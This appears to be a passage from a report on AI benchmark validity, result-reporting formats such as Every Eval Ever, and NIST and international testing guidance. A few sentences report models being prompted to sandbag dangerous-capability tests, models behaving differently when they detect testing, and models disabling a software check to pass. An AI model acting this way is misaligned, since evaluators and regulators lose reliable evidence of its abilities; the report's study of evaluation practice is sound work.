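To find out how other benchmarks compare, Bean and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for language-model benchmarks, which left 2,189 papers. A language model screened out those that clearly did not fit, leaving 522. A group of 29 experts read these, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each one.

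| Link in the chain | What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Definition | The definition is contested (share of those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Task | The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Items | All items come from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Metric | Scoring relies at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
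| Metric | The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Claim | The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Together, the figures on definitions mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely accept. A contested definition is not always a fault. People disagree about what "harmlessness" is, but a benchmark that tells readers which definition it uses can still be useful. Most of the papers also compared models without using statistical tests to check whether chance could explain the differences, which is harder to excuse.

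Convenient data can distort a test in ways that are easy to overlook. Pupils sit the AIME mathematics competition without calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore provides little evidence of how well a model handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Because it records what papers report, a sound test with a poor write-up would count as weak.

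*BetterBench*, published a year earlier, mainly assessed whether benchmarks were well built and usable. Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 criteria, such as whether the creators define the tested ability, involve experts in the subject, publish the code and name a contact person. They scored 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion. Sixteen were for general-purpose models, including MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and BIG-bench, and eight were for other kinds of AI, such as MedMNIST for medical images. MMLU came last with an average of 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers routinely reported results on both side by side without mentioning this difference in quality. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results.

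All the criteria carry equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability being tested. Reuel and colleagues left construct validity out of their assessment because judging it would take detailed work by experts in each field. A high score therefore shows that a benchmark is well documented and maintained, which makes it easier for others to check whether it measures the right thing.

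Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed published criticism of benchmarks. They began with well-cited critical papers, followed their references and the papers that cited them, and kept work from 2014 to 2024 that mainly addressed the shortcomings of benchmarks. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) gives the total as about 110 studies. Because the team selected papers for being critical, the review describes what can go wrong but does not estimate how often it does.

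It sorts the problems into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation to commercial pressure, and several concern validity directly. Blodgett and colleagues studied four benchmarks for fairness in language processing and found that they did not define ideas such as "stereotype". Blagec and colleagues compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not match those needs, and the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently had no benchmark.

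### Finding the faulty questions

MMLU alone has about 14,000 questions, so checking every one by hand is slow. Truong and colleagues use models' answers to decide which questions an expert should read first.

Their method starts from an assumption behind most rankings, that a model's average score captures everything important about its performance. If that is true, and answers to different questions are independent once ability is taken into account, the formula from the previous section that links right answers to ability and difficulty must hold. A more able model is then more likely to get every question right. For any two questions *j* and *k*, this gives

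Cov(X_j, X_k) = Cov(p_j, p_k) ≥ 0

where X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the probability of a right answer at a given ability. Only ability links the two answers, and it pushes both in the same direction. A question that correlates negatively with the others breaks the rule.

Suppose 80 models answer one question with a correct answer key and one with a wrong key. Ten models get credit for both questions, 30 only for the first, 30 only for the second, and ten for neither. The covariance between the two scores is (10 × 10 − 30 × 30) / 80² = −0.125. It is negative because strong models answer the second question correctly and are marked wrong.

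The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. One MMLU question on econometrics referred to "question 21", which the benchmark does not include. In a Thai exam, the scanning software had misread the numeral seven as three, so the correct answer was no longer among the options. On GSM8K, the expert found 16 bad questions that an earlier revision had missed.

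Such faults can change a model's ranking. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second on GSM8K after researchers revised the benchmark. But some of the numbers have been misreported. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but that is the highest of the nine results. It also says that 5% of benchmarks could have serious flaws, but the 5% in the paper refers to questions in GSM8K.

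The method needs answers from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, which the creators of a new benchmark may not have. The method also depends on the benchmark measuring a single ability. If some questions mostly test reading and others mostly test arithmetic, a good question may correlate badly with the rest and look faulty. Missing faulty questions is a more serious problem for validity. If every positive X-ray in a test showed a chest drain, models that had learned to spot drains would do well throughout, and no question would stand out.

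### Comparing one test with another

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. One way they check a test is to compare its scores with those from other tests. Scores on two tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and less with scores on a test of something else, such as knowledge of history (discriminant validity).

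The second check is difficult with language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that applying a latent factor model, psychologists' usual statistical tool, to benchmark scores produces one dominant factor. This factor looks like an "ability" but seems to mostly reflect model size. Computer scientists have a rival method that predicts scores from scale, but it ignores measurement error.

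Kearns combines the latent factor model with the scale-based method. In his model, a language model's size influences a set of abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some error in the last step. On results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, his model fitted the data better than the latent factor model and removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on held-out tests better than the scale-based method. People still have to judge whether a statistical factor should be called "mathematical reasoning".

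Kearns also argues that many flawed tests together can give a better estimate of an ability than any one of them. This works when their errors are unrelated. If all the mathematics benchmarks had leaked into training data, averaging their scores would not remove the error.

Safety tests have a similar problem. Eriksson and colleagues cite Ren and colleagues, who found that many widely used safety benchmarks, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA, correlate strongly with general capability. A company could therefore train a more capable model, see its safety scores rise and announce that the model was safer, even if serious biases remained.

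### What developers put in their announcements

Most people meet benchmarks in companies' announcements of new models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counts 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

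Developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench's creators designed it to evaluate coding, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it that way. Some listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". GPQA's creators designed it for research on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot easily check, but companies now cite it as evidence of what their models can do. GPQA did well in *BetterBench*, but a well-constructed test may still be unsuitable for a purpose its creators did not have in mind.

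Criticism of a benchmark seems to have little effect on whether the announcements mention it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the announcements came after that report.

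Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks companies highlight work less as standardised measurement than as "flexible narrative devices" that serve a company's position in the market. Their data show clearly that readers can't use release announcements to compare most models, but the evidence about companies' motives is weaker. Release announcements are a form of advertising, and the study left out model cards, the technical documents where developers usually report safety results, which helps explain why none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety. Some of the variety in benchmarks is also to be expected, because the study covers models that produce text, images, audio and video, which need different tests.

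The changing labels are stronger evidence for the marketing claim, although a programming problem does require reasoning. The same is true of the finding that developers had fully or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models. A direct test of the claim would compare a company's published results with those it left out. If the missing results were mostly from tests on which the company trailed its rivals, they would strongly support the claim. Baack and colleagues had only the published results, so they could not make this comparison. Even if companies did report selectively, each published score could be accurate and each benchmark valid, but the set of scores as a whole would be misleading.

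### Can any benchmark measure "general" ability?

Nearly three quarters of the announcements (74.5%) cited at least one of five leading benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. Although labelled as general, these benchmarks lean heavily towards science and mathematics. GPQA Diamond, for instance, is 47% chemistry, 43% physics and 10% biology.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset could live up to the label of a "general" benchmark. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms are arbitrary (one is devoted to carrots), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

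Raji and colleagues point out that a benchmark is a finite set of data that particular people collected for particular reasons. To represent a general ability such as language understanding, they argue, its tasks would have to follow from a theory of what that ability consists of. ImageNet and GLUE, their two case studies, instead use tasks and data that were readily available. High scores therefore support claims about those tasks and little else. Raji and colleagues contrast this with the shared tests that the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored from the 1980s for jobs such as speech recognition. Researchers could check whether those tests resembled the job. Later benchmarks kept the method of shared testing but used it to measure abstract abilities instead of specific jobs.

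*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) applies a similar argument to general intelligence. A correct answer does not reveal how the model reached it, since a model might solve a test of common sense as a mere classification problem. On this view, benchmarks are appropriate when the task itself is the goal, as in reading X-rays. The chest drain example shows that the choice of images matters even then.

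These arguments concern what a finite test can prove, so they do not imply that models lack general ability. Raji and colleagues also accept that benchmarks are useful. Someone choosing between two models may not need to know what a score means in absolute terms, as long as the better model scores higher.

Some evidence supports this more modest use. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark of bibliographic tasks, ranked 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, by how well they handled the subjects of texts. The order was similar on two collections of real records. Before running three of the four versions of the task, the researchers set a pass mark of a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. All eight comparisons passed, even after the researchers dropped three of the models.

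*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed at first, but became much more consistent once each model had adapted to the task. Part of the original difference therefore seems to have come from how familiar each model was with the type of question.

A common test can thus rank models usefully, but whether the ranking carries over to another task should be checked each time. The dominant factor that Kearns describes suggests that almost any broad test will place a very large model above a very small one. That factor is probably less useful to a buyer choosing between two models of similar size. This is consistent with what Raji and colleagues say. MMLU can be good evidence that one model answers exam questions better than another, but poor evidence that it understands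 language better in general.

### Would a compulsory benchmark make things worse?

A regulator could end the fragmentation by making every developer report the same benchmark. The danger is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This already happens with voluntary tests. Bean and colleagues point out that researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark end up with methods that suit it, even if nobody cheats. The problem is worse when models have memorised the questions. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 easy programming problems from the website Codeforces. It regularly solved those published before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones.

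A legal requirement to use a benchmark would make it more important that the benchmark measures what it claims to. It could also narrow research. Koch and Peterson, cited by Eriksson and colleagues, think benchmarks have already done this by rewarding small improvements to proven methods.

Some developers might even want a low score. The EU's AI Act provides for benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk and so face extra duties. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could be prompted to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while still performing well on tests of harmless ones. A developer could exploit this to avoid regulation, a practice known as sandbagging.

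However, a compulsory test would stop companies from reporting only the benchmarks on which their models do well. Training a model for the test also does less harm when the test closely resembles the job. If a benchmark consists of varied, correctly labelled X-rays like those hospitals handle every day, training a model to do well on it teaches the model to read X-rays. Where evaluators cannot prevent practice, they could give every model the same amount of it before testing, as in the comparison of GSM8K and MathQA. They could also replace the questions regularly or keep them secret.

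All this evidence comes from voluntary benchmarks, so the effect of a compulsory one can only be inferred. A single test that was public, never changed and carried legal consequences would probably make teaching to the test worse. Using several tests that change over time and stay close to real uses would reduce this risk, but would make results from different years harder to compare.

Eriksson and colleagues doubt that regulators need standard benchmarks and would rather standardise how people judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy. The checklist from Bean and colleagues and the criteria in *BetterBench* are early attempts at this, but they could become targets too. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise a benchmark's score by meeting the easiest criteria first, although they think the resulting benchmark would still be better than one that met none. Benchmark organisations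 may not welcome the extra work. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers behind the search for faulty questions, told Stanford HAI that the reaction had been "mixed": most people agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

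## Common formats for recording and publishing results

To judge a benchmark, or to find out why two scores on it differ, readers need to know how the evaluator ran the test. That information is often missing, and what exists is scattered across papers, leaderboards, blog posts and log files in different formats. Every Eval Ever, a common format that Batzner and colleagues described in June 2026, is meant to bring it together. It consists of a metadata schema (an agreed list of fields), software that converts existing results, and a public database on Hugging Face. The project launched in February 2026, according to *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project.

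### One record, field by field

Each record is a text file of field names and values that describes one evaluation run of one model. The fields form five blocks: the source of the result, the model, the settings, the scores and, optionally, the answers to individual questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes a real record for OpenAI's GPT-4o on HELM Capabilities, a suite of five benchmarks.

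| Block | What the record contains | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Type "documentation"; organisation CRFM; relationship "third party" | The result comes from a published leaderboard, and the evaluator, a Stanford research centre, did not develop the model |
| Model | GPT-4o, version of 20 November 2024; platform "unknown" | The exact version is clear, but not which service hosted it |
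| Settings | Harness HELM, version "unknown"; no temperature or token limit | Nobody could repeat the run exactly from this record |
| Scores | 0.713 on MMLU-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better, and five other scores | The model got about 71% of the questions right |
| Individual answers | None | Nobody can check which questions it got wrong |

The fields for scale and direction prevent mistakes in interpreting scores. A score of 0.31 would be good on a measure of toxic output and poor on a programming test.

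When a record includes individual answers, a companion file lists each one with its prompt, reference answer and score. For agents, the file can also include every tool call. A researcher can use the files from two models to compare them question by question.

### From a log to a public record

Few evaluators would fill in these fields by hand, so the project provides converters for three harnesses: HELM, LM Eval and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. Each harness stores similar information differently. HELM spreads it over at least four files, so the converter takes the list of metrics from one, the prompts and outputs from another, and the score for each question from a third. Inspect AI uses a single log, from which the converter infers the type of test. For instance, if the log contains messages from a tool, the converter labels the task as agentic.

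LM Eval combines the name of a metric with the name of the filter applied to the answers, as in "exact_match,none". The converter separates the two and attaches the standard error to the score. LM Eval also records whether a higher score is better, but the schema records whether a lower score is better, so the converter reverses the value.

Conversion sometimes involves guesswork. If LM Eval's log has no numeric score for an answer, the converter enters zero and marks the answer wrong. Anyone who reused the file without checking would then count a missing score as a failure by the model.

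The contributor next submits the files to the database, where a validation program checks that the required fields are present, that each value has the right type, and that fields with fixed options contain one of them. It warns about likely duplicates but does not reject them. A maintainer then reviews the submission and adds it. These checks cover only the form of a record, so the program would accept a value mistyped as 0.173 instead of 0.713.

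Every run gets its own random identifier, so the database can hold conflicting results. It keeps both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, for example, and the harness field shows why they differ. Maintainers do not rule on which of two sound runs is correct, and they never edit a record's results after accepting it. A correction is a new record, linked from the old one. A retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. If a developer objects to a score, maintainers can mark it as disputed and invite a new run. This procedure was untested when Batzner and colleagues wrote their paper, because no dispute had arisen.

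### Who chose the fields

The project grew out of a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Its organisers followed the example of Croissant, a shared format for describing datasets. They collected structured feedback from about 40 researchers and less structured comments from about 110, including people who build benchmarks, harnesses and leaderboards.

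A proposed field was included only if at least one existing framework or publication already reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected that others would be able to report it in future. Anything else went into a free-form field or was dropped. Core contributors resolved disagreements by consensus. For later changes, maintainers can decide by majority if they cannot reach consensus, provided they record the objections.

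These conditions kept the schema realistic, but they also prevent it from having a field for any detail that nobody reports yet, however useful that detail might be.

The database also accepts incomplete records. Only a few fields are compulsory, such as the model, the source and the score. If temperature were compulsory too, the database would have to exclude most published results. The drawback is that a valid record can contain very little information about how the test was run.

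Contributors still disagree about some basics. In July 2026 the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* listed 79 open comments on the current version of the schema. When a website such as LLM Stats republishes other people's scores, it is unclear whether the field for the evaluator's relationship to the developer refers to the website or to whoever ran the test. A proposed fix would choose the latter. Another commenter pointed out that the schema doesn't mark a suite's average as an average. The GPT-4o record, for example, lists a "Mean score" of 0.634 in the same way as the benchmark results it summarises.

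### What the records leave out

By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. The number of models is too high because the database counts each name as a separate model. For example, the list of the 25 most frequently evaluated models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet".

Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field was filled in, averaged over the 31 formats. Every record included the model's name, and 96% linked to a source. But only 27% included the inference platform (the service that ran the model), 23% included the temperature or the token limit, and 3% included the model's licence.

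The figure for the platform falls to about 2% if every row counts equally. Suppose format *k* has n_k rows and a share r_k of them name the platform. The two averages are

average over formats = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_31) / 31

share of all rows = (n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2 + … + n_31 r_31) / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_31)

If one format has 100 rows that all name the platform and another has 9,900 rows that never do, averaging the two formats' rates gives 50%, while averaging over all rows gives 1%. The real database is similarly lopsided, with 71% of its rows coming from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. The paper's detailed breakdown is slightly worse than its headline figure. The platform field is blank in 80.6% of rows and "unknown" in another 18.4%, so only about 1% name a platform.

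The average over formats describes a typical format and the share of rows describes a typical result, but neither measures how often evaluators withhold information. An evaluator who runs a model on local hardware has no platform to name, and the schema has a separate field for the inference engine. A paper may also give its settings in an appendix or in code that is never added to the record. IBM Research presents the 2% as how often "model providers" identified their platform, but most of the rows come from papers and leaderboards, so the figure is little evidence of what providers disclose.

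Even incomplete records save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost up to $368,000, assuming 1,000 questions per benchmark and an expensive model. This estimate excludes agents and reasoning models, which cost far more to test.

### Adding context to a score

Evaluation Cards, also from June 2026, is a website that combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. To decide what a good report should contain, Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice. They also interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations (the paper's abstract says ten). Policy staff wanted clear takeaways, while technical evaluators wanted the details of the method, so the site has a plain-language view and a research view of the same data.

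The software first matches different records of the same model, metric or benchmark. In a check of 200 names of each type, it correctly matched 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. It then places each score in a hierarchy, from a family of benchmarks down to a single metric. It splits the GPT-4o record into six results. Five are grouped with other organisations' scores on the same benchmarks. The sixth is the mean, which the software labels as a summary and leaves out of rankings.

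The site calculates four "signals" from the combined data. The paper applies them to 101,843 results according to its abstract, or 101,955 according to its main text.

| Signal | How it works | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if the temperature or token limit is missing; agents need three more fields | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one field |
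| Completeness | Gives the share of 28 fields that are filled in for a benchmark | The median benchmark scores 10.7% |
| Provenance | Shows who reported a score and whether anyone else did | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark have only one reporting party |
| Comparability | Flags scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | 94 of the 181 groups with scores from several organisations exceed this |

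Most results fail the reproducibility test, even though it is lenient. A result needs only a temperature and a token limit to pass, although the prompt and the inference engine can change a score by many points. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator had reported a score for the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the required settings, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators'. The EvalEval Coalition's live site, *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now shows that 78% of results have missing settings. The change could reflect better reporting, a different mix of results or a change in the rule.

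The median completeness score of 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields, seems low mainly because most benchmarks did not yet have a generated description. Many of the fields come from these descriptions, which a separate program produces from papers and code repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks on which GPT-5 has results, those with a generated description averaged 93% completeness and the others 11%. A well-documented benchmark could therefore score badly because the program had not yet processed it.

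The comparability signal has flagged some large gaps between reported scores. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Two organisations reported MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", but this example from the paper is less convincing because Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and they may have tested different ones. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and the 181 groups are a tiny, unrepresentative part of the data. Disagreement is common among results that can be compared, but its overall frequency is unknown.

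A blank in the data can mean that a converter or a leaderboard lost the information, so the EvalEval Coalition's description of every undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made", in its help pages, is too strong.

### Documenting the test instead of the run

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a questionnaire from Meta's AI research group, is aimed more at getting an author to explain why a test is a good one, which neither of these projects does. Its 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, cover who made an evaluation, what it measures, where its data come from, how it is scored, and what evidence there is that it is reliable and valid.

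| | Eval Factsheets | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A test | One run of a model | All collected results for a model or benchmark |
| What the author discloses | Purpose, ability tested, data sources, scoring method, validation, known limitations | Evaluator, model version, settings, scores, individual answers | Almost nothing new; one voluntary field on whether a model or benchmark is still maintained |
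| Who does most of the work | The author | A converter, if a log exists | Software |

The example factsheet for the programming benchmark HumanEval warns that the tests are public, so models may have trained on them; that the format of the prompt can change performance by 10%; and that the benchmark is unsuitable for judging whether code is secure. A record in Every Eval Ever has no dedicated fields for such warnings, but the factsheet does not show which prompt a particular company used to get its score, so readers need both documents. An author has to write the factsheet only once.

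Written answers also need checking. The example factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, gives the test's size as 80 questions but describes it as a continuously updated "arena". That description fits Chatbot Arena, a related project, much better. A validation program that only checks whether fields are filled in would not detect this mismatch.

### What a better record cannot fix

Complete documentation does not make a test valid, and neither does a common protocol. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation. For this reason they award no grades or pass marks, but they admit they cannot fully prevent the misreading.

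The formats also depend on people using them, especially the developers, whose records had the largest gaps. The most promising step so far is a tool that copies scores from Every Eval Ever to the models' own pages on Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record. Before proposing a new score, it checks for existing ones and flags any conflict. The only benchmarks it supports are MMLU-Pro, GPQA, GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam. A model's author can also reject a proposed score or hide it on the model's page, although the record remains in the database.

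There is little evidence that organisations outside the project have adopted the schema. Drupal, which makes open-source software for websites, proposes to use it as the basis for its own AI test results. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* documents a separate format for the company's evaluation tools, in which each entry needs only a problem number and a score. Converters can translate between such formats, but they cannot recover settings that were not recorded.

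Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to document their methods openly but to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. In Every Eval Ever, a setting can be recorded as "unknown" either because the evaluator deliberately withheld it or because nobody wrote it down.

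## Public guidance on running tests, and tests kept secret

Public bodies are trying to make AI testing more uniform by publishing guidance on how to run tests, and they have begun to run their own tests using questions that developers never see. Guidance can prevent many of the faults and inconsistent choices behind conflicting scores, but it can't stop a model from memorising public questions. Keeping the questions secret makes memorising much harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good.

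### From an objective to a working test

The main American text is NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI companies, released it on 30 January 2026, and NIST took comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. *Best Practice*, a July document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft and still links to the January text.

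The two documents are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement between independent documents would be. CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the preliminary consensus from that meeting as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts. The members finished their document around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026).

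The public guidance documents differ more in scope than in advice. Some details of the NIST draft reported here come from *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) by The Box Commons, which wants independent credentials for AI agents.

| | NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | The network's document |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks |
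| Agents | Included: scaffolds, budgets, rules for when to stop | Excluded, though many of the practices carry over |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | Only through automated security benchmarks | Excluded, even when automated |
| Results | Practices on statistics, sharing data and wording claims | Interpretation excluded, but evaluators should report uncertainty |

The network also leaves out studies of how much a model helps people with a task, tests of how a model tends to behave, and advice on building new benchmarks. NIST plans guidance on further types of evaluation.

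Both documents start with the objective. The first of NIST's nine practices is for evaluators to define what they want to measure and how they will use the result. The network asks them to define what they are measuring precisely, note what the definition excludes, and measure separate skills separately. These instructions put into practice the advice on construct validity given earlier in this report.

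*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends automated benchmarks mainly for structured tasks with answers that software can verify and that stay the same over time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read some of a benchmark's questions themselves, and to avoid benchmarks that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. It also warns that automatic grading can tempt people to measure whatever software can grade. Evaluators should decide deliberately whether to automate, and compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.

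The evaluator then designs the protocol, which should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use and stay within budget. Internet access is an important setting, because a model that can search the web may find the answers.

When the code is ready, the network recommends small trial runs before the full one. Evaluators should number each version of the test and keep complete logs, including those of any AI judge. They should also record the model version, the hosting company and the exact code version. Keeping and publishing these records would fill many of the blanks in the Every Eval Ever database.

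Debugging continues throughout testing. The network's list of common problems includes refusals, badly formatted answers, a hosting company that runs a degraded version of the model, and models that behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. Models also cheat, for instance by disabling a software check that their code would fail. Evaluators should read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs, and compare their scores with published ones. In the cybersecurity audit described earlier, either step would probably have shown that GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% was false.

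Many published scores come from developers, and comparing results with them can bias an independent evaluation. An evaluator who investigates only results below the developer's figure will tend to correct errors that lowered the score and miss those that raised it, so the independent score will drift towards the developer's. Surprisingly high scores therefore need as much scrutiny as low ones.

An evaluator with little money will struggle to take all these steps. The network does not say which ones to put first, so its guidance is less useful to the small firms it hopes to help.

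### The same prompt or the best prompt

The hardest question in the network's document is how much of a test should be identical for every model. The network advises always keeping the scoring identical, but adapting prompts when the aim is to learn a model's full ability.

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same multiple-choice questions, using two prompts. Prompt 1 requires only a letter, while prompt 2 requires an explanation followed by a letter. With either prompt, an answer earns a point if its final letter matches the key.

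| | Prompt 1: letter only | Prompt 2: explain, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 74% |
| Model B | 68% | 86% |

A wins by 14 points when both models get prompt 1, and B wins by 12 when both get prompt 2. If each model gets the prompt that suits it best, B wins by 86% to 82%. Each comparison is fair in some sense, but they are useful for different purposes. A company whose software can only read a single letter should buy A, while one that can write its own prompts should probably buy B. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack needs each model's best result, since an attacker will try more than one prompt. Requiring prompt 1 for every model would put B 18 points below its best result.

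Adjusting the prompts creates a new problem, because an evaluator who tries enough of them will find one that does well by luck. Imagine 20 prompts that are all equally good, each giving a true accuracy of 80%. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error of each score is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 4 points

If chance affected each score independently, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 87%. The prompts are all tested on the same questions, so the real inflation would be smaller, but whichever model the evaluator spent longest on would still benefit most.

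The network considers tuning on the questions that produce the reported result among the most common and consequential mistakes. To avoid it, the network recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. Evaluators explore with 2 to 5 questions, adjust prompts and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

Reporting results only on questions that weren't used for tuning keeps a lucky choice of prompt from inflating the score, but it makes the score less precise. With a benchmark of 500 questions, an evaluator might explore with 5, tune on 370 and report results on 125. At 80% accuracy, the standard error doubles from 1.8 points to 3.6. A quarter of GPQA-Diamond would be only about 50 questions, with a standard error of almost 6 points, which is too large to separate most leading models. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb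 and says that the number of tuning questions usually matters more than their share. For a small benchmark, it may be better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere.

The network asks evaluators to record every configuration they tried and why they dropped it, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It does not set a limit on tuning. A natural compromise would be to give each model the same number of attempts or the same budget, and to publish the score from a common prompt next to the tuned score, so that readers could see both the 68% and the 86%.

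### What commenters wanted from NIST

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the only known ones are those their senders released. They mostly praise the draft and ask NIST to widen its scope.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy says too little about agents. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs. They measured four aspects of reliability:

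- Consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded instructions, altered data and technical faults.
- Predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety: how much harm its failures do.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of attempts on ten tasks. The first always completes the same seven tasks and fails the other three. The second has a 70% chance of completing any task on any attempt. After five attempts at each task, the first agent will have a perfect record on seven tasks. The second has only a 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% chance of a perfect record on each task, so on average it will have a perfect record on fewer than two. A company could use the first agent for the seven tasks it completes and give the other three to people, but it would have to check everything the second agent did.

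Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks and newer models may behave differently. But their distinction between accuracy and reliability doesn't depend on the size of that gap.

They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton team ran each task five times, which is enough to expose an erratic agent but not to show that an agent is dependable. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time still has a 59% chance of completing it five times in a row. Evidence about rare failures would require many more runs.

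Faulty tasks also distort these measurements. Some tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, had grading errors, so agents that were confident and right but got no credit looked overconfident. Using only verified tasks improved predictability scores for almost every agent.

Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups were more concerned with what evaluators choose to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) draws on a trial in which the Alliance applied the draft guidance to language models that recommend homes. The Alliance tested for racial bias and for steering (directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race). It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, because evaluators can follow the later steps correctly and still miss discrimination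 they did not set out to measure.

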